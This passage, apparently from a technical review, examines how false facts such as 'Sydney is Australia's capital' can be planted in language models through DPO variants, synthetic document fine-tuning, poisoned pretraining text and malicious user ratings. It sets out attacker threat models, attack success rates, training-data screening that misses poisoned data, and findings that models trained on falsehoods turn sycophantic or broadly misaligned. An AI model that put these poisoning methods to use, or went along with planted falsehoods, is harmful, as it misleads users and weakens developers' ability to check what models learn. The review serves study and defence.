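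| Ordinary DPO | 88.5 / 80.6 | 47.1 / 39.9 | 50.4 / 28.0 | 58.7 |
| KDPO | 92.5 / 92.8 | 47.7 / 46.3 | 52.9 / 47.8 | 61.9 |

After 100 edits, ordinary DPO already had most of KDPO's advantage in locality over SFT, so KDPO's modifications added little. They helped much more after 500 edits, perhaps because small unintended changes accumulate. But on Llama 3 8B, with a dataset of recent facts, ordinary DPO and KDPO were almost level even after 500 edits. Edit success was 89.1 per cent for DPO and 89.5 per cent for KDPO, and locality was 41.0 and 40.3 per cent.

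The SFT baseline may also be weaker than it needs to be. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) points out that editing studies typically train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next, so later edits can overwrite earlier ones. Standard fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset repeatedly in small batches. Someone who has already collected all the false statements could train this way too, so the locality gap probably overstates the disadvantage of SFT.

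Some of the other baseline results are hard to explain. With AdaLoRA, another fine-tuning method, edit success on Llama 3 8B was 27.9 per cent after 100 counterfactual edits and 81.9 per cent after 500, although more edits should make the task harder.

Another problem is that some editing studies use teacher forcing in testing as well as in training, so the model sees the correct start of the answer before it predicts each later token. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that success rates fell for every method it tested when models had to continue from their own words instead. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats this free generation as a core test, because many editing methods do well with teacher forcing but much worse without it.

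Rozner and colleagues don't state which procedure they used, but their sample outputs look like the product of teacher forcing. For a question with the target "Columbus Blue Bombers", they list the unedited model's answer as "us Blue Jackbers". A model writing freely would be unlikely to produce that, but it makes sense as separate guesses at each piece of the target. Their edit success figures may therefore overstate how often a user would see the edited answer.

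Other studies use an even weaker test. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), a widely used measure counts an edit as successful if the new answer has a lower loss than the old one. The failed edit that left Sydney with a probability of 0.04 and Canberra with 0.02 would pass.

A model can score badly on locality tests before anyone edits it, so a score of 42.5 per cent does not by itself show that editing destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 8B on a different editing dataset. On one of two accuracy measures, the model scored 35.7 per cent on about half of the questions and zero on the rest. Comparisons between methods on the same questions are therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

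### When the rejected answer is already right

Using the model's own answer as the rejected one works only if that answer is wrong. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara examine a case where it is often right. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles from QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. They then built preference pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one.

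In one pair, the question is how a character called Charlie reacts to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. The chosen answer gives a few sentences of reasoning and then option C, that the building's grandeur feels hollow without living people. The rejected answer is longer and worded differently, but it also gives option C. Ordinary DPO would make the rejected answer less likely even though it is correct. About two thirds of the pairs had the same problem.

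To find these pairs, Yamamoto and Kawahara had a judge model, GPT-5 mini, score how well each rejected answer agreed with the chosen one on the facts, from 0 to 1. They counted scores below 0.5 as a factual difference. The judge found such a difference in about 11 per cent of the QuALITY pairs when it compared only the two answers, and in about 33 per cent when it also had the source article and a further adjustment marked down generic answers.

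The SD-DPO method trains as usual on pairs with a factual difference. When the answers differ only in style, it swaps the preferred and rejected labels, so training favours the model's own wording over the reference answer's. Each swapped pair has a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a factual difference.

The paper illustrates the weight with five pairs, two that differ in fact and three that differ only in style. Every pair adds one unit of push towards the chosen style, and the first two also add one unit each towards the correct fact. Ordinary DPO therefore gives five units of style and two of fact. Dropping the three style-only pairs would still leave two units of style. SD-DPO instead swaps those three pairs and, with p = 2/5, gives each a weight of 2/3. The style total is then 2 − 3 × 2/3 = 0, and the two units of fact remain.

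This cancellation is exact only at the first training step, and only if the difference in style is the same across pairs. Later in training, style effects return. The QuALITY model wrote 28 words on average before preference training and 15 after ordinary DPO, which favoured the short reference answers. At its best checkpoint, the SD-DPO model wrote 200 words, and by the end of training 14 per cent of its answers repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. In early runs the model could hardly stop generating text because the swapped pairs penalised the marker that ends an answer, so Yamamoto and Kawahara had to exclude that marker from the loss.

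SD-DPO still improved accuracy where ordinary DPO did not. The second benchmark in the table, AToKE, tests facts that change over time. In one of its 8,819 cases, the model has to name the footballer Brian Kidd's club before and after his 1974 move from Manchester United to Arsenal.

| Stage | QuALITY, best accuracy | AToKE, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.2% | 0.086 |
| After continued pretraining | 56.2% | 0.885 |
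| Then ordinary DPO | 52.8% | 0.738 |
| Then SD-DPO | 59.2% | 0.982 |

The QuALITY figure of 52.8 per cent is for DPO with the original paper's settings. Better settings raised it to 56.8 per cent, about the same as with no preference stage. Removing the pairs whose rejected answer was right did not help either, giving 56.1 per cent at the learning rate SD-DPO used. SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers, reached 57.3 per cent, so differences in answer length explain part of ordinary DPO's failure.

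SD-DPO's score of 59.2 per cent on QuALITY makes its gain look more secure than it is. Over three runs, its accuracy averaged 58.6 per cent at the best checkpoint but 56.8 per cent at the end of training, only 0.6 points above the model before preference training. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score favours any method whose accuracy rises and then falls.

The AToKE results are stronger, although Yamamoto and Kawahara ran each condition only once and used a judge model to mark the answers. They repeated the comparison on two other models, and ordinary DPO did more damage when more of the rejected answers were right. Accuracy fell from 0.844 to 0.485 on Qwen3-8B, where 87 per cent of the rejected answers were right, but only from 0.684 to 0.673 on Gemma4-E2B, where 27 per cent were. SD-DPO improved both models.

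The paper also lists a score of 0.464 for ROME, a mechanistic editing method. That score comes from an earlier study that used an older six-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and a different evaluation procedure. The gap between 0.464 and 0.982 therefore doesn't measure how much better SD-DPO is than ROME.

Most of the new knowledge came from continued pretraining, which raised AToKE accuracy from 0.086 to 0.885 before preference training began. Preference training with SD-DPO then made the model better at producing facts it had mostly already learned.

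### Building pairs for a false claim

If a developer wants the model to say that Australia's capital is Sydney, nearly every rejected answer the model generates will differ from the chosen answer on that fact, because the model nearly always says Canberra. Ordinary DPO would then rarely suppress the answer the developer wants.

The confusion between fact and style remains, though, and SD-DPO's solution no longer works well. If p were 0.99, each swapped pair would have a weight of 99, and the outcome would depend on a few examples. If p were 1, there would be no pairs to swap. The developer would have to add ties or write the two answers in the same style. The natural choice is a minimal pair such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra".

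Minimal pairs whose sentences differ only in one city are likely to score high on CHES, the similarity measure that Razin and colleagues linked to displacement. The pair that best isolates the claim may therefore also be among the most likely to shift probability to a third answer. Adding an SFT term or regenerating the rejected answer, as KDPO does, might reduce this risk, but neither Rozner and colleagues nor Yamamoto and Kawahara tested for it directly.

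Planting many falsehoods at once creates another problem. If the chosen answer is false in every pair, chosen and rejected answers differ systematically in whether they are true. By the reasoning of Moya and colleagues, a model that represents whether statements are true could learn to favor false answers in general. Pairs on other subjects in which the true answer is chosen would counteract this. The ordinary feedback that made up most of Hillel and colleagues' poisoned dataset may have had this effect, but their experiment didn't test it.

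KDPO's ablation provides some indirect evidence that false edits are harder to contain than true ones. The table below compares ordinary DPO after 500 counterfactual edits and after 500 edits from WikiData recent, a set of facts added to WikiData after July 2022.

| Model | Edit success, counterfactual / recent | Locality, counterfactual / recent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 66.2 / 71.3 | 17.4 / 32.9 |
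| Qwen1.5-7B | 77.1 / 87.1 | 20.8 / 34.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.6 / 84.8 | 28.0 / 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1 / 89.1 | 18.1 / 41.0 |

Both scores were lower for the counterfactual edits in all four models. Something other than falsehood could explain this, since the datasets cover different subjects and use different test questions. Recent facts also often add an answer where the model had none, and the newer models may already have been able to state some of them before the edit. Still, the lower scores are a reason not to assume that results on true updates carry over to falsehoods.

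SD-DPO's success is especially hard to transfer to falsehoods, because it depended on knowledge the model had already learned in continued pretraining. To teach a falsehood, a developer could choose one to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability, such as, probably, the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. The developer could also first train the model on documents that assert the falsehood, as in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF).

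KDPO shows that such preparation isn't always necessary. With a high learning rate and repeated cycles, it made Llama 3 8B give most of the made-up answers in its test. But portability was only 31.2 per cent, so the model usually failed to apply the change to related questions. A model edited this way might name Sydney as Australia's capital and still place the federal parliament in Canberra. If Australia really moved its capital, thousands of documents would describe the new parliament building and the relocated embassies, and continued pretraining could use them. If the change were false, the developer would have to invent that material.

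## Whether the model believes the false answer, and what follows when it does not

A model that has learned to say "Sydney" may return to "Canberra" as soon as a user objects, and its activations may still represent the new answer as false. Experiments with SFT suggest a wider risk, because models that learned to state things they still represented as false also began to give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects.

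### Testing belief depth

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where the claim is true, because the claim alone leaves too many details unspecified. For example, the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether the length of the year changes.

They first tested whether the model used the claim. For example, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven. Other questions asked about consequences without mentioning the claim, such as the safety rules in a commercial bakery. The most indirect were Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from assumed quantities. To estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, the model has to consider how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

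The researchers then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. A judge model decided whether each reply better fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers excluded ambiguous replies, so the scores are shares of the remaining replies.

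Finally, Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of truth probe. They trained the standard probe on true and false answers to general knowledge questions, and counted a falsehood as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. The adversarial probe was a harder test because it searched for any direction in the activations that separated planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 facts without planting them, trained the adversarial probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. The planted truths kept the probe from succeeding just by recognising material from synthetic documents. If it still identifies a falsehood, they take this as a sign that the model's activations encode whether the claim is actually true, even when its answers don't reflect it.

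### How prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF compare

Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one. AlphaEdit is a mechanistic editing method that changes one association at a time, so they broke each description into single-sentence edits. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per fact.

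In August 2022 Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion protections. One of the planted falsehoods was that it had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. When the researchers warned each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model corrected itself, and the AlphaEdit model gave the true result.

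The other facts mostly followed this pattern, although prompting, like SDF, changed what the model did in practical tasks and estimates. AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, and adding more rewordings of each edit didn't help. It was somewhat disadvantaged in this comparison because it suits short associations, such as a country and its capital, better than a story of several paragraphs.

The results for SDF depended on how plausible the falsehood was. Slocum and colleagues sorted their facts into four classes:

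| Class of false fact | Example | SDF model under challenge | Adversarial probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept the claim | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept the claim | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly kept the claim | Detected them |
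| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave it up | Detected them |

The results for events after the cutoff are the least impressive, because the model had learned nothing that contradicted the false version and often treated it as plausible before SDF. The results for events before the cutoff are better evidence, because SDF had to displace something the model had learned.

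The standard probe was much easier to fool. Except for the egregious facts, it classified most of the falsehoods as true and the matching truths as false after both prompting and SDF. A system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so a probe that it can fool is a poor test of lasting belief.

The adversarial probe has the opposite weakness, because it can detect differences unrelated to disbelief. The synthetic documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web text, and part of the probe's signal seemed to track how normal a statement looked. Slocum and colleagues therefore don't treat detection as proof that the model disbelieves a claim.

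SDF models were hard to argue out of their false beliefs, and often tried to persuade the model arguing with them. Longer reasoning made little difference. Even when told to look for contradictions, Qwen3-32B changed position partway through its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Belief dropped substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a search result supporting the falsehood swayed the unedited model about as much, so the drop is better evidence that models readily follow a source they are shown than that the planted belief is shallow.

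The best predictor of an edit's success was the probability that the unedited model assigned to the false option in a multiple-choice question. It accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. The model's rating of a claim's plausibility predicted success less well. By that measure, the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital might be easier to implant than most other claims that contradict basic geography.

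### What the SDF results suggest about preference pairs

The three methods did not include DPO. Slocum and colleagues also fine-tuned on paraphrases, plain expository text and synthetic chats, but none of these uses a rejected answer. These experiments are still useful for guessing how deep a belief from preference pairs would go.

In one comparison, the researchers used 40,000 training texts each time and varied their diversity. At one extreme, every text was a paraphrase of the same description. Diversity hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved answers to indirect ones. Preference pairs that all contrast Sydney with Canberra are closer to the paraphrases than to the diverse texts. KDPO's low portability fits this pattern.

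Synthetic chats implanted the false facts as well as documents did when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's messages. Training on the assistant's messages alone, the usual practice, implanted them less well. DPO also trains only on the answers. But GPT-4.1 took up the false facts strongly from synthetic chats, so the chat format doesn't rule out deep belief.

The most suggestive experiment added warnings to the training data. When every document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, the model still came to believe all but the egregious claims. But when the training chats contained a system prompt that called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true, the model stopped stating them once the prompt was removed. Slocum and colleagues suspect that this second kind of training changed how the model plays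 a role but not how it ordinarily answers. Preference training could work either way, with the model taking "Sydney" as information about Australia or learning that people want to hear "Sydney".

### What preference training does to a signal for falsehood

The closest evidence from preference training concerns sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false claim. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) considers a model that agrees with a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The model may have missed the error, or registered it and agreed anyway.

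Attention heads are the components of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Pandey ranked the heads in twelve open models by how differently they responded to true and false claims. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the highest-ranked heads were the same whether the claim came from a user seeking agreement or stood alone. Silencing these shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. So the model could still tell true claims from false ones about as well as before, but it objected to the false ones much less often.

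Pandey then used DPO to make two models less sycophantic. In half of the 1,000 preference pairs, a user proposed a wrong answer to a trivia question and the chosen reply corrected it. In the other half, the user was right and the chosen reply agreed, so that the model wouldn't just learn to contradict people. Sycophancy fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral-7B-Instruct and, on this test, from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma-2-2B-IT.

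A probe for falsehood worked almost as well after this training as before it. Pandey trained the probe to recognise users' wrong claims and tested it on standalone statements. Its score is the chance that it rates a random false statement as more likely to be false than a random true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO against sycophancy | After DPO with shuffled labels |
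|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

All the changes are smaller than the 0.05 margin Pandey set in advance. DPO can therefore change a model's answers greatly while leaving an internal signal for falsehood nearly intact. The evidence is stronger for Mistral because the probe was mediocre on Gemma to begin with.

This training rewarded the model for correcting errors, though, so there was no reason to expect it to remove the signal. The probe's questions also came from a different part of the trivia dataset than the training pairs, so the score measures the signal in general and doesn't show what happened to the particular facts in the training data. For example, training a model to give the wrong capital for Australia could change how it represents that fact without affecting the score.

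Pandey also reports a case in which preference training made a model less truthful. Zephyr-7B, which Pandey describes as a DPO refresh of Mistral-7B, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original. The correlation between the heads' importance for sycophancy and their importance for judging standalone statements barely changed, from 0.846 in Mistral to 0.848 in Zephyr. The model endorsed more falsehoods with little change in which heads responded to them, although its developers weren't trying to plant any particular claim.

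### Falsehoods in continued pretraining

Training on plain text can change the network more deeply. Churina and colleagues continued pretraining models on text about 52 questions and varied the share of the text that gave the false answer. Qwen2.5 models of four sizes wrote the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when a tenth of the text was false, 27 to 33 per cent when half was, and more than 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent was. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for every share from half upwards, which doesn't match the detailed results.

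Models tended to keep preferring the true answer over a long stretch of training and then switch suddenly. When all the text was false, a visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or roughly 100,000 tokens.

To find where in the network this happened, the researchers estimated which answer each layer would favour if processing stopped there. The preference for the false answer appeared mainly in the late layers, from about 25 to 36. Replacing a poisoned model's activations with those of the clean model restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. This helps locate the damage, but it doesn't show that the poisoned model still contained the correct information, because the clean model's activations could have supplied it.

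Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones or those tied to a date, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that claims contradicting basic knowledge are the hardest to implant. These findings may be compatible, because Churina and colleagues measured the preference between two answers to one question, while Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a claim survived criticism. It may be easier to change a model's direct answer about a common fact than to change everything connected with that fact.

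### Training a model to say what it does not believe

Fine-tuning a model on harmful data in a narrow field, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly in unrelated fields, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested whether false but harmless answers can have the same effect, using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

The researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In a solution from the mildest level to an arithmetic problem whose answer is 108, the model used the right method but made an error at the end and answered 110. In one from the worst level, it misread most of the problem and answered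 240. For trivia, an answer from the mildest level placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one from the worst level described it as floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and then asked it unrelated questions from two existing tests of misalignment, one by Betley and colleagues and one known as the UK AISI set. In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent after training on the mildest level to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it tended to become, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI set. The model mostly kept its general ability, so the misaligned answers don't seem to result from a general breakdown.

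After this training, the model wrote wrong answers to new questions on the same subject, but still gave the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suggest that it causes the misalignment. Poisoned user feedback can also produce a gap between open answers and forced choices.

Few developers would train a model on thousands of absurd answers, so the team went on to change single facts. They used twelve facts that the model clearly knew, including the result of the Brexit referendum and the legalisation of cannabis in Germany. For each fact they produced two sets of false answers:

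- In the instructed version, a system prompt told the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, on the basis of one false claim, and never to admit that the claim was false. For Brexit, the claim was that Remain had won.
- In the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

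Each set had a matching control with true answers. The researchers deleted the system prompts before training, so the model learned only from ordinary questions and answers. In the experiment where Slocum and colleagues told a model to pretend, by contrast, the instruction stayed in the training data, so the model could associate the falsehood with it.

To measure how much belief in the truth survived, the researchers subtracted a truth probe's average score for the planted false statements from its average for true statements about the same fact. They divided the difference by the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. After training on the instructed answers, every model stated the falsehood, but models that still represented the truth more strongly tended to be more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI set.

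These figures are imprecise because they come from only a dozen facts. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9. The 0.96 figure also excludes a fact about Pluto, which produced more misalignment than the surviving belief would predict.

The immersive answers produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Most of the models trained on these answers represented the false claim as truer than the correct one. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that developers should check whether a model has come to believe an update as well as whether it can state it. This applies to honest updates too, because a model represents a fact as false when it contradicts what the model has learned.

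### Screening the data for the more harmful version

A developer would have trouble finding the more harmful version by inspecting the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran several screening methods on the data for seven of the facts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2 per cent. Both can detect open harm, since the judge flagged 95.5 per cent of a dataset of bad medical advice and Llama Guard flagged 75.8 per cent. But Llama Guard also flagged 48.8 per cent of a prudent financial advice dataset, so it was partly reacting to the topic.

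The team also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. They ran each dataset through the model before fine-tuning and measured how far its activations moved along eight of these directions. Both false versions scored higher than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method can detect falsehood. But the two false versions scored about the same on most traits, even though one led to more misalignment.

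Sycophancy was the exception, scoring higher in the instructed answers on all seven facts. The researchers are wary of relying on this because the prompt told the model to assert the claim without qualification, and the score may simply reflect that instruction. A simple classifier based on word counts told the two versions apart 89.3 per cent of the time, but only 59.6 per cent of the time on a fact it hadn't seen in training, which is not far above chance.

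### Does disbelief cause the misalignment?

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues varied how wrong the answers were and how they framed the false facts. Models trained on the true versions of the single facts gave misaligned answers at the normal rate, so something about the false data caused the misalignment. But the researchers measured belief without varying it independently, so the experiments can't show that disbelief was the cause.

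The surviving belief and the misalignment could also both come from the model learning to act like a liar. The instructed answers came from a model told to mislead, and traces of that role may remain in the text. Training on them could teach a model the same role, which it could play without changing its mind about the facts. The truth would then survive in its activations as a symptom of the role, not as the cause of the misalignment. This explanation fits the finding that, at the same level of surviving belief, the immersive answers led to less misalignment than the instructed ones. The framing must therefore have had some effect that the belief measure doesn't capture.

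The probe results are also hard to reconcile across the two experiments. In the single-fact experiment, misalignment was highest where the probe still separated truth from falsehood well. With the graded answers, the probe separated them less well as the training data got worse, and misalignment rose. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues count both cases as internal inconsistency, but the mismatch in the single-fact experiment is between the probe and what the model writes, while with the graded answers it is between the probe and the model's multiple-choice probabilities. Because internal inconsistency is used to explain misalignment under opposite probe results, it needs a more exact definition before anyone can test that explanation properly.

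A better experiment would keep the training text the same and vary whether the model believes it. Researchers could first use SDF to make a model believe the falsehood, then train it on the instructed answers. If disbelief causes the misalignment, this model should be less misaligned than one trained without the SDF stage. If the liar's role is the cause, the SDF stage should make little difference.

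The original experiment also left out a useful comparison. The team began with 20 facts and dropped eight because the model had never known them, arguing that such facts reveal nothing about belief and misalignment. But if their account is right, training the model on false versions of these eight facts should do little harm.

### Effects on the wider representation of truth

Training on falsehoods may also change how a model represents truth in general, which would make truth probes harder to interpret. An informal experiment used SDF to plant three egregious falsehoods in separate copies of 3B and 8B Llama 3 models. A probe then estimated the probability that simple statements were true. In the unedited 8B model, the average estimate was 0.90 for true statements and 0.02 for false ones, a gap of 0.88. After SDF, the gap was between 0.67 and 0.78. In the 3B model, the gap fell from 0.86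 to between 0.76 and 0.79. Retraining the probe on the edited models didn't remove the effect.

Training the larger model on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged, but training it on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75. Unfamiliar text can therefore have a similar effect even if it isn't false. The amount of training may also matter, since the larger model's gap shrank most for the falsehood with the most documents and least for the one with the fewest.

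### What would have to hold for DPO

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO. They cite Slocum and colleagues for the claim that several methods, including DPO, implant beliefs to different degrees, but Slocum and colleagues compared prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF, not DPO.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' result would apply to DPO only if preference training changed the model's answer but left its representation of the truth in place. The case for this is fairly good. Pandey's probe kept working after DPO, KDPO's edits often didn't change answers to related questions, and Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that preference training mostly changes access to knowledge. None of this work measured what remains of a true fact after DPO has trained a model to deny it. If the truth does remain, DPO may look like a mild intervention for that reason, but on Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' account it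 would be riskier.

The cause would also have to be the model's disbelief, not traces of a liar's role in the text. A developer who writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" by hand leaves few such traces. But DPO might teach a general preference for falsehood in another way, because unlike SFT, it shows the model the true answer and marks it as the worse one.

It is also unclear whether the effect would spread to other subjects, as it did with SFT. Preference training usually changes the weights less, which might limit the spread. But the DPO loss does not directly constrain the model's behaviour on other subjects unless the data include ordinary pairs about them.

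Villegas-Suarez and colleagues already have most of the data for a direct test. Their false datasets and true controls answer the same questions, so pairing the answers by question would produce preference pairs. Researchers could train one model to prefer the false answers and another to prefer the true ones, then measure surviving belief and misalignment in both.

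## How false preferences enter training data and how many it takes

So far, the person planting a falsehood has been a developer who writes every preference pair and runs the training. People with much less access can also affect what a model learns, but they control only part of each example, and the ordinary data around it can weaken their influence.

### Who can reach the training data

Whoever runs the fine-tuning controls the prompts, answers, labels, β, learning rate and number of steps, and can leave out all ordinary feedback. Rozner and colleagues had this much control when they tested KDPO.

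A company that offers preference training as a service has almost as much control over training. The customer uploads a dataset and gets back a model. In between, the company could relabel pairs, add new ones or change the loss. Inspecting the uploaded dataset would not reveal these changes, because they happen afterwards. Hillel and colleagues cite Entezami and Naseh's work on hostile training platforms, which concerned RLHF with a reward model.

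A dataset supplier can write whole pairs, such as one with "Sydney" as the chosen answer and "Canberra" as the rejected one. But the developer decides how much other data to mix in and how long to train.

An annotator usually sees a prompt and two answers, and can only choose which is labeled better. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, call flipping these labels arguably the most realistic way to attack preference data. The method is very limited for most falsehoods, because an annotator can mark Sydney as the better answer only if the dataset asks about Australia's capital and one of the two answers says Sydney. A good model rarely makes that mistake, so the opportunity may never come up. The risk is greater for popular misconceptions, which models produce more often.

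An ordinary user of a chat assistant writes the prompt and rates the answer, but the model writes the answer. The user can't submit a false statement for training unless the model produces it first.

People with no access to preference data can still publish a falsehood on the web that ends up in the text developers collect for pretraining. Preference training may then fail to remove it.

### Planting a claim through ratings alone

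Developers have generally considered user ratings low-risk. Hillel and colleagues list three reasons for this view and test each in their experiment: many honest ratings should outweigh a malicious one, preference training supposedly changes only tone and style, and users can't write the answers they rate.

The attacker in the threat model is a single user with no special access, who chooses prompts and rates the responses. The developer later trains the model on those ratings together with everyone else's. The model has to state the falsehood before the attacker can rate it up, so the attacker uses a prompt that makes the model give the false statement about as often as a harmless one. The attacker then rates the false statement up and the harmless one down. After training, the researchers ask the model about the subject without the special prompt.

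How often the model already gives an answer explains the attack's success better than the paper's claim that the attacker picks prompts where the model's implied reward starts near zero. Before training, the implied reward is zero for every prompt, so it doesn't set those prompts apart. A thumbs-up does little for an answer the model already gives almost every time. In the table-like model used earlier, the push on an answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the answer's probability, so it is 50 times as strong at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.99. But if the answer is very rare, the user hardly ever gets to rate it.

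When given such prompts, GPT-5 produced the planted statement in 43 per cent of trials and Qwen2.5-7B in 47 per cent. Zephyr-7B-beta, the model in the main experiments, included it word for word in 68 per cent of its responses, sometimes with extra text around it. The researchers tested the prompts on GPT-5 but did not train it.

The researchers built the training data themselves rather than submitting ratings to a live service. In the standard run, they poisoned 200 of 2,000 examples and took the rest from a public feedback dataset. The table shows the results for invented entities such as the "wag". In the direct-access run, they inserted the false answers to plain questions directly into the data. The other runs used only data a user could have produced.

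| Access and training method | Poisoned examples | Planted claim in forced choices | Planted claim in open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 5% | not given |
| Direct access, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |
| User ratings, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% | mostly reverted to prior knowledge |
| User ratings with the target question added to the prompt, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 65% | mostly reverted to prior knowledge |
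| The same, larger run, KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | not given | 16% |
| User ratings, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | "11% relative to" the untuned model | 5% |

The rise from 5 to 51 per cent is large, but each forced choice had only two options, so a model choosing at random would also pick the planted claim half the time. The ratings therefore removed the model's preference for the true option but did not clearly create one for the false option. The 65 per cent result is better evidence of a new, though moderate, preference.

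The attack mostly failed on open answers, which are closer to what a user would see. The model reverted to its prior knowledge in runs of up to 5,000 examples with up to 40 per cent poisoned. In what the paper calls a preliminary experiment, it stated the planted claim only 16 per cent of the time even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. With direct access, 200 examples had been enough to reach 93 per cent.

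This gap most likely comes from the special prompt. Someone with direct access can pair a plain question with a false answer, but the user's false answers all follow an unusual instruction. The model can learn to prefer the false answer after that instruction without changing how it answers the plain question. Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect with SFT, where a model trained to pretend that a claim was true dropped the claim once the instruction to pretend was gone. Adding the target question to the prompt raised the forced-choice result from 51 to 65 per cent, which fits this explanation, but open answers still mostly reverted to prior knowledge.

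GPT-4o graded the open answers. Human reviewers agreed with all the final grades they checked, but the researchers had already revised the grader's instructions after earlier mistakes. Grading errors are unlikely to explain a difference as large as that between 16 and 93 per cent.

The same attack worked better on computer code. After training with 200 poisoned examples, Zephyr left out a standard security check in 60 per cent of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to make it contradict what it has learned. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a false claim's starting probability predicts how well it can be implanted.

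### Does the attack work with DPO?

The abstract of the paper's ICLR 2026 version states that the effects Hillel and colleagues found "persist under both KTO and DPO optimization", and the main text calls the effects under the two methods comparable. The reported numbers don't support that description. The 11 per cent reported for DPO could mean that the model chose the planted claim 11 per cent of the time, or 11 percentage points more often than the untuned model. Either result is far below the 51 to 65 per cent that KTO achieved with the same data.

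The comparison is less clear for open answers, because DPO's 5 per cent is low but KTO also had almost no effect at that dose. DPO may therefore be weaker than KTO at changing forced choices but about equally weak at changing open answers.

Part of the difference may come from the training settings. The researchers kept these as close as possible to the KTO settings, changing them only where DPO would otherwise have been unstable. One replication can't rule out that DPO might need a higher learning rate or more steps to have the same effect.

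The paper also credits both KTO and DPO with "deep factual re-mapping" based on its direct-access results, but it reports those results only for KTO. KDPO is better evidence that a DPO-style loss can replace a fact, although Rozner and colleagues also controlled the training itself.

### Does the number of false examples matter, or their share?

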